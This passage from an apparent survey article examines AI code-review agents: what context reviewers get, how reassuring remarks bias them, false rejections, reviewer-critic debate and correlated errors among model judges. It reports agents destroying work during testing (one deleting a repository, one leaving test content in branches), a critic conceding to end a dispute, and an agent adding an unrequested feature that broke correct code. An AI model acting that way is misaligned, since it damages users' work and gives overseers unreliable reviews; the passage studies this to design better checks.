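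According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A useful review could therefore get no credit if the tests rejected the correct solution it led to.

### The changes or the whole trajectory?

The four review designs were combinations of what the reviewer saw and how it was instructed. Every reviewer saw the task and the author's changes, and some also saw the trajectory. Task-first reviewers drew up their list of checks from the task alone, while claim-guided reviewers also looked for the author's assumptions and claims and tried to disprove each one.

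Zhang and colleagues built VisualBench, a set of 18 visual tasks such as making a playable game or an animated poster. Human raters compared the results with and without a check, not knowing which was which. The net preference is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. The test used only claim-guided reviewers.

| Reviewer saw | Approach | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | VisualBench |
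|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Task-first | +6.9 | +6.6 | – |
| Changes | Claim-guided | +5.9 | +5.1 | +21.2 |
| Trajectory | Task-first | +9.5 | +3.9 | – |
| Trajectory | Claim-guided | +8.4 | +6.1 | +13.2 |

Gains on Terminal-Bench were larger when the reviewer saw the trajectory. Much of the work there can be setting up services or running commands, and a list of changed files may reveal little about it, though the study did not test this explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, seeing the trajectory helped with one approach and hurt with the other. On visual tasks, raters preferred the results when the reviewer had seen only the changes. They still did when reviewers had to look at the finished work on screen, although the gap narrowed to 23.8 against 21.6 points.

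The visual averages also depend heavily on one model. For Qwen3.8-Max, the net preference was 82.8 points with only the changes and 71.1 with the trajectory. The other six models averaged about 11 and 4 points, respectively. Reviews with only the changes still did better, but the typical benefit of a review was much smaller than the overall averages.

The reviewers in these experiments were told either not to trust the author's reasoning or to treat every claim as a hypothesis, so the results do not show what happens when a reviewer reads a trajectory uncritically. In an earlier experiment, Qwen3-14B could often escape the influence of old reasoning when it read that reasoning as notes that might be outdated. A reviewer without such a warning might therefore do worse.

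Including trajectories also made reviews 29% to 43% more expensive on the two coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the task and the changes by default, which seems reasonable given the cost and the mixed results.

Giving a reviewing agent more background about the code can also make its reviews worse. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight models on proposed changes to real software and compared their comments with those of human reviewers. No model found more than 31% of the problems that the human reviewers had raised. The models did worse when given a structured description of the surrounding code than when shown the changed lines alone.

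Whether the background is relevant seems to matter. *AACR-Bench* (2026) describes reviews in which a search program picked extra code for the model in advance. The program often picked code unrelated to the problem, so the model reliably caught only faults visible in the changed lines, such as spelling mistakes. The paper favours agents that look up what they need during the review. Neither benchmark gives a reason to withhold the user's requirements.

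### Assurances that the code is fine

An author often reports that the work has passed its tests, which may make a review worse even if it is true. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with different remarks about it. In one pair of conditions, they told the models that an automated security analysis had marked the code as safe or as vulnerable. In another, they said that the code had or had not passed security checks.

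The table shows results for 435 C and C++ code samples with a security flaw and 435 matching samples without one. Each figure is the change, in percentage points, when the remark was reassuring instead of alarming.

| Model | Marked safe: flaws flagged | Marked safe: false alarms | Passed checks: flaws flagged | Passed checks: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −28.1 | −32.4 | −10.1 | −12.9 |
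| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −4.3 | −5.3 | −7.8 | −16.1 |
| GPT 5.2 | +9.3 | +10.9 | +0.5 | +1.4 |

Claude flagged far fewer flawed samples after a reassuring remark than after an alarming one. GPT 5.2 flagged more after a reassuring remark that gave an explicit verdict, and the remark about passing checks hardly affected it. Part of each difference may come from the alarming remark rather than the reassuring one.

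In every case, false alarms rose or fell along with the number of real flaws flagged. The remarks changed how often the models called code vulnerable but didn't make them better at telling flawed code from sound code. In the tests that varied the author's reputation, between 49% and 55% of the samples the models flagged had a flaw. Half of all the samples had one, so flagging at random would have been about as accurate. Models also often changed their answer to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw.

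The instructions for a review can have a similar effect. When the instructions mentioned that recognising safe code keeps development running smoothly, models flagged an average of 25 percentage points fewer of the flawed samples than with neutral instructions. A warning that a missed flaw could lead to a security breach barely changed the average. All eight models flagged fewer flaws with the wording about smooth development than with the warning. An orchestrator trying to finish a task could easily write something like the wording about smooth development.

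*Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) reports an even stronger effect in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The models looked for code smells, which are signs of poor design such as overlong functions. When told that an analysis tool had given no warnings, neither model found more than 18% of any of the four kinds of smell, and for one kind both found none.

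However, that prompt also told the models that the smell was definitely absent and asked them to answer "none" to match the tool, so some of the failures may have come from following the instruction. The result is a clear reason not to tell a reviewer what to conclude, but merely mentioning a passed test is probably less harmful than the result suggests.

Fahad and colleagues also tried a prompt that presented the assurance as an unverified claim and asked the model to list evidence from the code before giving a verdict. The models then found between 35% and 63% of each kind of smell. The prompt changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much calling the assurance unverified helped by itself. A harness can avoid the problem more simply by leaving the assurance out and having the reviewer run the tests.

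### Running the work without changing it

In the harness study, the reviewer worked in the same workspace as the author. It could run the program, the project's tests and small tests of its own. Its instructions were to keep its own files in a temporary folder and never to change the work, even to repair an obvious fault.

Testing can damage the work being tested, as it did when some agents checked their own. One task was to set up a server that published the contents of two branches of a code repository. After a completion gate prompted Kimi-K2.7-Code to recheck its work, the model pushed test content to both branches, left it there and failed the task. In the run without the gate, it restored the required content and passed. On the same task, Qwen3.7-Max deleted the repository to prepare for another test, thereby removing a script that the server needed.

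A reviewer with the same access could cause the same kind of damage, and the author might not notice. Giving the reviewer a separate copy of the workspace would protect the work better than an instruction alone. The copy would need to include any databases and running services the tests depend on, or the reviewer might test something different from what the user will receive.

The review must also leave time for repairs. In one task, a reviewer correctly found that a program written by GLM-5.2 did not finish cleaning up after it was cancelled. The run reached its 45-minute limit before GLM-5.2 had fixed the problem. An earlier review would have left more time, but a reviewer that starts too early will report unfinished parts that the author was about to complete.

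### Rejecting correct code

A reviewer that looks hard for faults may also report faults that don't exist. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a description of a function and either a correct or a faulty version of the code. The models had to decide whether the code met the description without running it. The simplest prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

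The table shows the results for three of the models on HumanEval.

| Model | Prompt | Correct code rejected | Faulty code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | Verdict and explanation | 58.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Verdict, explanation and fix | 73.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict and explanation | 34.1% | 1.2% |
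| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict, explanation and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict only | 25.6% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict and explanation | 23.2% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict, explanation and fix | 34.1% | 5.5% |

All three models rejected at least 23% of the correct programs with every prompt. Asking them to fix the programs they rejected made them reject more, and the increase was largest for GPT-4o. The prompts asked for the verdict first, so the written explanation could not have informed it.

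False alarms are a greater problem in practice than they appear from these percentages, because most finished work may be correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are faulty. A reviewer with Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rates on the longest prompt would reject 99 of the faulty programs but also 324 of the 900 correct ones, so about three out of four rejections would be wrong.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of them, the model rejected the program for a supposed logic error, often without giving an example that would show it. In another 14%, it added a requirement that was not in the description. Complaints about style or speed were much rarer, so asking a reviewer to ignore style would remove few of these false rejections.

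The models in this test are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and letting them run the code would have exposed many of the mistakes. For example, a reviewer that claims a program fails on an empty list can check by running it on one. Jin and Chen propose testing both the original program and the reviewer's corrected version to see whether the correction was needed.

How the author responds to a false alarm also matters. Google Labs' *Mixture of Mixture of Agents*, which describes an experimental coding system called MoMoA, notes that models often accept criticism even when it is wrong. The harness study's overall results include the damage from false alarms, because the score drops when an author breaks a correct program after a review. Reviews still helped on average in that study, but the task-first review with the trajectory lowered GLM-5.2's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.4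 points.

### Agents with opposed roles

Another way to limit false alarms is to have a second agent challenge the review. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tested this with three agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main agent writes the code, a reviewer examines it, and a critic examines the review. The reviewer and critic exchange messages until they agree, for up to five rounds. None of the agents may edit the code during this exchange. The main agent then revises the code, and the process repeats until the reviewer and critic immediately agree that nothing is wrong.

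The comparison included MARS, in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent combines their reports. The table shows the share of tasks solved, except for SWE-PRBench, where the score is F1 against human reviewers' comments.

| Method | LiveCodeBench | SWE-PRBench (F1) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | – | 71.6% |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 | – |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 0.503 | – |
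| MARS | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Reviewer and critic, revised prompt | – | 0.533 | – |

Qiu and Gill used 105 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench. The reviewer and critic did best on these, but they could send the code back repeatedly, while the methods with one or two reviewers allowed only one revision. Some of the ten-point lead over a single reviewer may therefore come from extra attempts.

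On SWE-PRBench, the first version did worst. In one case, the reviewer approved some code, but the critic raised a real problem. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave way, and the final review left the problem out. In another case, the critic agreed with all of the reviewer's doubtful comments and added one of its own. The two agents were supposed to reach a shared verdict, so agreeing was the easiest way to finish.

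Qiu and Gill then changed the rules for disagreement. The critic had to agree, cite code that contradicted the review, or state a concern that it could not support with code. The reviewer had to answer a concern by citing code that confirmed or refuted the reported bug. This raised the score from 0.457 to 0.533. They designed the change after studying failures on the same benchmark, so a test on new examples could show a smaller gain. The scoring also counts a valid comment as wrong if no human reviewer made it.

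The result on SWE-bench Verified is the most useful in practice because it covers all 500 tasks. Adding the reviewer and critic raised the number of solved tasks by 18 and used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the main agent alone. Qiu and Gill did not test the reviewer without the critic there, so the result does not show whether the critic was worth adding.

Two of these tasks show how the exchange could help or harm. In one, the reviewer made the same mistake as the other methods and accepted a repair that treated only the symptom of a bug. The critic caught this, and the main agent fixed the cause with a shorter change. In the other, the reviewer raised the case of a user calling a certain function separately. Nobody had asked for this to work, but the critic did not reject the question. The main agent added the feature, removed something that other code relied on, and failed a task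 that it had solved without review.

MoMoA assigns two agents with conflicting instructions to each part of a project, for example a cautious developer and an inventive one, and requires each to question the other's assumptions. A separate validation stage compares the result with the original request. The system can also consult a sceptical expert, which runs on a larger model and sees the request, the files and the changes, but not the conversation that led to the question.

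Another MoMoA tool deals with misleading framing. When an agent is stuck on an apparent contradiction, the tool has a model rewrite the agent's account of the problem to assert the opposite just as confidently. Another agent then reads both versions and tries to reconcile them. This might counter the kind of assurance that misled the models in Shahriar and colleagues' study, but nobody has published a test of it.

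Google Labs reports that MoMoA with the smaller Gemini Flash models often produces better work than a simple agent with Gemini Pro, but gives no benchmark results. MoMoA makes at least seven calls, even for a task that one call could solve. Its most common failure is doing correct work but delivering too much or too little for what the user wanted, which is the same kind of problem as the unrequested feature.

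### A reviewer for the customer database

For the customer-database case, these results suggest a fuller specification than the one the orchestrator gave the reviewer:

1. Give the reviewer the requirements in the developer's own words, including the rule that the older of two duplicate records must survive. In *PerspectiveGap*, models often left this kind of background out of reviewers' instructions.
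2. Show it the changed lines and let it search the rest of the repository. In *SWE-PRBench*, background prepared in advance made reviews worse, and *AACR-Bench* favours letting the reviewer look things up.
3. Leave out the author's statement that all tests pass. A similar remark made Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flag fewer flaws in the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues.
4. Leave out the trajectory at first, because it raised the cost of reviews and did not help consistently. If the reviewer cannot tell what the author did, provide the trajectory with a warning that its claims may be wrong.
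5. Use a fresh session and, if possible, a different model. This is the arrangement that Zhang and colleagues found to work, even with a reviewer that cost less than most of the authors.
6. Have the reviewer run the function on a copy of the database with test records of its own. One pair of duplicates should have an older record that nobody has updated recently, since that is the record the function wrongly deletes. The COBOL bug came to light through an input that the author had not tried.
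7. Forbid changes to the original code and data. Kimi-K2.7-Code failed the server task because it left its own test content in the finished work.
8. Require a failing test, or a requirement and the line that breaks it, for every reported bug. The reviewer can list other concerns as questions but should not ask for new features. Unsupported claims about logic were the most common reason for false rejections in the study by Jin and Chen, and an unrequested feature spoiled a correct solution in the one by Qiu and Gill.
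9. Start the review while there is still time for repairs, and send the findings to the author unedited. The author should reproduce each bug before changing anything, as Qwen3.7-Max did with the COBOL program. If it cannot reproduce one, the orchestrator should look at the evidence before asking for a change.

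## How much does each further reviewer add?

The specification for the customer database has one reviewer. A harness can easily start several in parallel, but each usually adds less than the one before, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. The size of the drop depends on how similar the reviewers' errors are and on whether the harness counts their votes or collects their findings.

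### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed why a group can be more reliable than its members. If jurors choose between two verdicts, each with the same probability above one half of being right, and they err independently, then the majority is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. When each juror is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three jurors is right 78% of the time, of five 84%, and of nine 90%. If each juror is right less than half the time, larger juries are less accurate. When each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of nine is right 27% of the time.

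Reviewers are independent if, once we know the correct verdict, learning that one of them got it wrong doesn't change how likely it is that another did. Nine reviewers that always make the same mistakes are no more accurate than one.

A majority vote can be wrong more often than any of the individual reviewers. Suppose exactly two of three reviewers make a mistake in 45% of cases, with each pair equally likely, and no one makes a mistake in the remaining cases. Each reviewer is then wrong 30% of the time, but the majority is wrong 45% of the time.

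### The effective number of reviewers

To measure how far a real panel departs from independence, researchers give every reviewer the same items and record a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct verdict. They then calculate the correlation between the records of each pair of reviewers and take the mean, *r*. If two reviewers are each wrong with probability *m*, the probability that both are wrong on the same item is

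*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.32, two reviewers would both be wrong on 10% of items if their errors were independent, but with *r* = 0.391 they are both wrong on 19%.

Averaging the records of *k* independent reviewers divides the variance of a single record by *k*. Correlation makes the variance of the average larger by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. The effective number of reviewers is the number of independent reviewers whose average would have the same variance:

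effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

For nine reviewers with *r* = 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, or about 2.56.

| Reviewers | Effective number at *r* = 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 20 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 2.52 |

### Nine judges with about two votes

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. On MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct.

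Kohli also simulated how the panel would have done if each judge had kept its own pattern of errors but made them independently of the others.

| Dataset | Panel vote | Best single judge | Simulated independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The panel's accuracy was about 8 to 22 percentage points lower than independent voting would give, and the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on every dataset. The panel was equivalent to between 2.18 and 2.48 independent judges. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges, or estimating their error rates statistically, closed at most 11% of the shortfall.

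Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the MNLI items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time when they agreed.

Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, since models can agree on a defensible reading that most people did not choose. But this cannot explain most of the effect, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer.

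The comparison with the best judge also slightly understates the panel's benefit, because Kohli needed the answer key to identify that judge. A developer without one might pick a poor judge. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on MNLI, so the vote was 4.5 points better than a randomly picked judge would be on average.

### Stronger models share more of their errors

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked panels of language models which of two responses was better. Their main panel used five small open models with two prompts each, making ten judges. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

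They also compared this panel with stronger models on 400 pairs of responses from a benchmark called RewardBench:

| Panel | Mean accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models, including those three | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
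| The six frontier models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models came from different companies, yet all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. They still performed far better as a panel than the ten small judges, even though the small judges' effective number was more than twice as high. Ties counted as wrong, which lowered the small judges' score. The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how accurate the panel is.

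An average correlation can also hide a group of judges that fail together. In one test, Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key so that judges biased towards the first or the second response shown were often wrong together. The estimated effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority vote had become less reliable.

Shared errors matter even with only one reviewer, because that reviewer can make the same errors as the author. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

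The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The grading models overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a mistake that both made counted as correct. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the grader gets 20 wrong, all among the 40 the model missed. If both give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 20, the grader marks 12 wrong answers as correct and gives the model a score of 72 instead of 60. The grader also underrates stronger models, because it marks their right answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

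### Does mixing model families help?

The evidence on mixing models conflicts. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, supports mixing. It reports a mean error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges, which combined various models and prompts, counted as only about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel outperformed each of its members. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that two agents with the greatest diversity it tested did better than 16 identical ones. It also found that a mixture of three models beat their average, which is easier than beating the best of the three. Kohli's panel also beat its members' average.

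Other results give little reason to expect that a reviewer from a new model family will add much. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was only 0.047 higher within families than between them, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different families, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93. Hossain and colleagues found that small judges from the same family made more similar errors than judges from different families on one dataset, but less similar errors on another.

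In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a review procedure with auditors from different model families. Two agents proposed quotations for or against a claim, an auditor judged what each quotation established, and a program derived the verdict. When the auditor was from the same family as the other agents, 79% of the verdicts the procedure reached were right. With an auditor of similar size from another family, 77% were right, and the verdicts were no more independent of the ones a single judge from the first family gave.

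A difference in ability between models can matter more than a difference in model family. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming puzzles and then reviewed them without running the code. The reviewer submitted the final program.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
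| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Changing the model helped in one direction and hurt in the other. Claude alone did slightly better than the best pair, at about half the cost. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a program trained to combine nine views from several verifiers scored 52.3%, while the best single verifier scored 59.3%, because the weak verifiers diluted the strong one.

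Mixing families therefore seems most promising when the models are about equally good at the task. When one is clearly better, that model alone is worth trying first, as with debate. This doesn't fully reconcile the studies, because the judges in Kohli's panel had fairly similar accuracy on MNLI, yet the panel did almost no better than its best judge.

### Voting on a verdict and pooling findings

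All of these panels voted on a verdict. When the job is to find bugs, reviewers can instead pool their findings, so the author learns of a bug if any reviewer reports it. In a vote, a bug that only one of five reviewers notices is lost.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of errors. If they miss them independently, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, both miss 0.16 + 0.39 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 25%. The second reviewer still reduces the share of missed errors from 40% to about 25%, so the correlation removes about two-fifths of the benefit.

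False alarms also accumulate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are faulty and each reviewer wrongly rejects 20% of the sound ones, with the same correlation of 0.39 between reviewers' false alarms.

| Rule for rejecting a program | Faulty programs caught | Sound programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer rejects it | 60 | 180 |
| Either of two reviewers rejects it | 75 | 268 |
| Both reviewers reject it | 45 | 92 |

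Pooling catches 15 more faulty programs but raises 88 more false alarms. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but misses more faulty programs. Pooling is the better choice when someone can check a finding with little effort, for example by running a test that the reviewer supplies. If every rejection leads to a rewrite, the extra false alarms could easily do more damage than the extra finds prevent.

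Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested combining the findings of two reviewers on the 30 pieces with 150 planted errors from *Cross-Context Review*. A fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7% of the planted errors. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64, or 42.7%.

Two reviewers with independent errors would have found about 96. The observed overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between the two models' misses, which is close to the value in the worked example.

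The mixed pair may have done better more because of GPT-5.4's ability than because it combined different models. On the 29 pieces where all the reviews succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The headline figures also come from the most favourable combination of runs. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude sessions found 30% to 43%.

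Running the same model several times can also find more problems, because its reviews vary from run to run. *SWR-Bench* (2025) used 1,000 proposed changes to real software, half of which needed no correction. In a single review, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 13.9% of the known problems. When it wrote ten separate reviews and merged them into one, it found 30.4%. The published scores imply that only about 17% of its comments were valid in both cases, so the number of false alarms also more than doubled.

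Most of the benefit came from the first five reviews. Five merged reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly higher than one review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (an F1 of 20.5% versus 19.4%) and cost about a third less.

Repeating one model's judgment improves a majority vote less than adding independent judges would. Pavlíček and colleagues had a small model judge 300 claims once, then judge each claim five times with the evidence in a different order, and took the majority verdict. The number of correct verdicts rose from 186 to 196, or from 62% to 65%. Five independent judges with the same accuracy would have reached at least 72%.

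Voting can also fail when reviewers or authors propose whole solutions. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) collected programs from ten models in five families and found that consensus-based rules often chose a popular but wrong program. A rule that favoured diversity did better, reaching up to 95% of the score a perfect selector could get from the same programs.

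### More reviewers or more rounds

In their harness study, Zhang and colleagues also measured how adding reviewers affected whether an agent finished its task. In one setup, several reviewers examined the work separately, and the author model received their combined findings before making repairs. In the other, the harness repeated the review after each set of repairs. Every reviewer again ran on Qwen3.7-Plus. The table shows averages over the seven author models on Terminal-Bench.

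| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two reviewers, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four reviewers, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One reviewer, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One reviewer, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Without review, the agents solved 56.8% of the tasks. The first reviewer added 5.9 percentage points, the second 1.7, and the third and fourth together 1.4. One likely reason for this decline is that the reviewers' errors are correlated. Another is that an author can't always fix a bug that a reviewer finds, and some failed attempts may have no bug that a reviewer of this ability could find.

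Four parallel reviewers and four rounds of review gave almost the same result, with a difference of 0.3 points, or only a couple of attempts. The parallel reviewers cost 19% less because the author had to resume work only once. But later rounds can catch mistakes that the author makes during repairs, which parallel reviewers never see.

The averages combine opposite results for individual models. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%. With so few tasks, the smaller change could be due to chance. Developers would benefit from testing a second reviewer or round on their own tasks before paying for it every time.

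### Which differences between reviewers matter?

Rewording the instructions does little to make errors more independent. In the panel tested by Hossain and colleagues, judges prompted in different styles made errors just as similar as those of judges prompted in the same style. Kohli tried new wording, a different order of the possible answers and more random sampling, and the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. But Kohli changed the prompt for all nine judges at once, so this test does not show the effect of giving each judge different instructions.

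Telling reviewers to look for different things is more promising. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small models could detect the vast majority of reasoning errors when given a collection of prompts with different checking strategies. But these prompts also produced false alarms on up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so the researchers had to find another set before they could use the models as general judges.

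The results of *SynthAVE* and Song give some support for using different models, but a developer can't assume that a different company's model will make different errors. The best way to find out is to give the candidate reviewers a few hundred items with known answers and compare their accuracy and their errors. Kohli's estimate of the effective number became stable at about 200 items.

The case for different evidence and tools is stronger in principle, because a test can reveal something that no reviewer could infer from the shared context. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a false report of a security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker learn about encrypted messages from how the software handled malformed ones. A single practical test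 refuted the report. If the agents' errors had been as similar as those of Kohli's judges, 80 agents would have been equivalent to about 2.5 independent reviewers.

This is one case. The panels studied by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues only read text, so their correlations may not apply to reviewers that run code. Tools alone do not guarantee varied reviews, since two reviewers that run the same tests will miss the same bugs. Eight more reviewers of the customer-database function would probably have approved it too if they had been given the same short description.

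## When does a team of agents do better work than one agent?

A team of agents can lose information in handoffs and still produce better work than a single agent, if dividing the task improves the work more than the handoffs harm it. Researchers have to test this by comparing the finished work and its price. The fairest comparisons give the team and the single agent the same information, tools and amount of computation, but few studies match all three.

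### Two essays from June 2025

Cognition and Anthropic published what looked like opposite advice one day apart. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan argued that splitting context among agents leads them to make conflicting decisions, as in the Flappy Bird example, and that developers should normally use a single agent. Yan also cited the coding tools of 2024, many of which had a large model describe a change and a small model make it. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the description, and by 2025 a single model more often did both steps. For tasks too long for one context, Yan suggested using a separate model to condense the history into key decisions and events, but warned that this is hard to get right.

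Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends subagents to search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, it outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

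The team also used far more computation. According to Anthropic, its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic did not report how a single agent performs with the team's number of tokens, so the 90.2% gain combines the effects of teamwork and more computation. However, a single agent might not have used the extra tokens well, because they would all have gone into one context.

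The two companies disagreed less than it seemed. Anthropic said teams were a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and it put most coding in that category. Its subagents only gathered information, whereas Yan mainly worried about agents that build parts of one product.

### What the two companies have changed since

Anthropic has given developers more ways to run teams of agents while warning them against using teams too readily. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes the agent teams feature that Anthropic added to Claude Code in February 2026. Once a user turns it on, a lead agent can assign research, debugging and programming to several agents that work in parallel and coordinate with one another.

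A month earlier, Anthropic had published guidance on when to use teams. Anthropic estimated that teams typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks (reported in Coleman, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*). It also wrote that some developers had spent months building elaborate teams, then got equivalent results by improving a single agent's instructions (quoted in panicdev, 2026, *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*). In April, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommended starting with the simplest design that could work.

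Cognition moved slightly in the other direction. In April 2026, Yan wrote that teams work best when one agent makes all the changes and the others advise or review. One such adviser is a stronger model that the main agent can consult when it gets stuck. This setup worked well between leading models from different companies, but poorly when the main agent ran on Cognition's small SWE-1.5 model, which was bad at choosing when to consult the adviser and what questions to send.

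Cognition's agent Devin can now manage other Devins on larger projects, such as a feature that takes ten separate code changes. The managing agents tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they did not know well, and to assume that the other agents shared their knowledge. Yan still called free-form swarms, in which many agents negotiate with one another, "mostly a distraction". These are reports from experience, and neither company published a controlled comparison to support its newer advice.

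### One agent against four team designs

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest controlled comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
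- Centralised: an orchestrator divides the task, checks what the subagents return and combines it, over several rounds.
- Decentralised: the agents discuss the task with one another and try to reach a consensus.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange messages directly.

The table shows the average share of tasks solved on the six benchmarks, for one agent and two of the team designs.

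| Benchmark | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |

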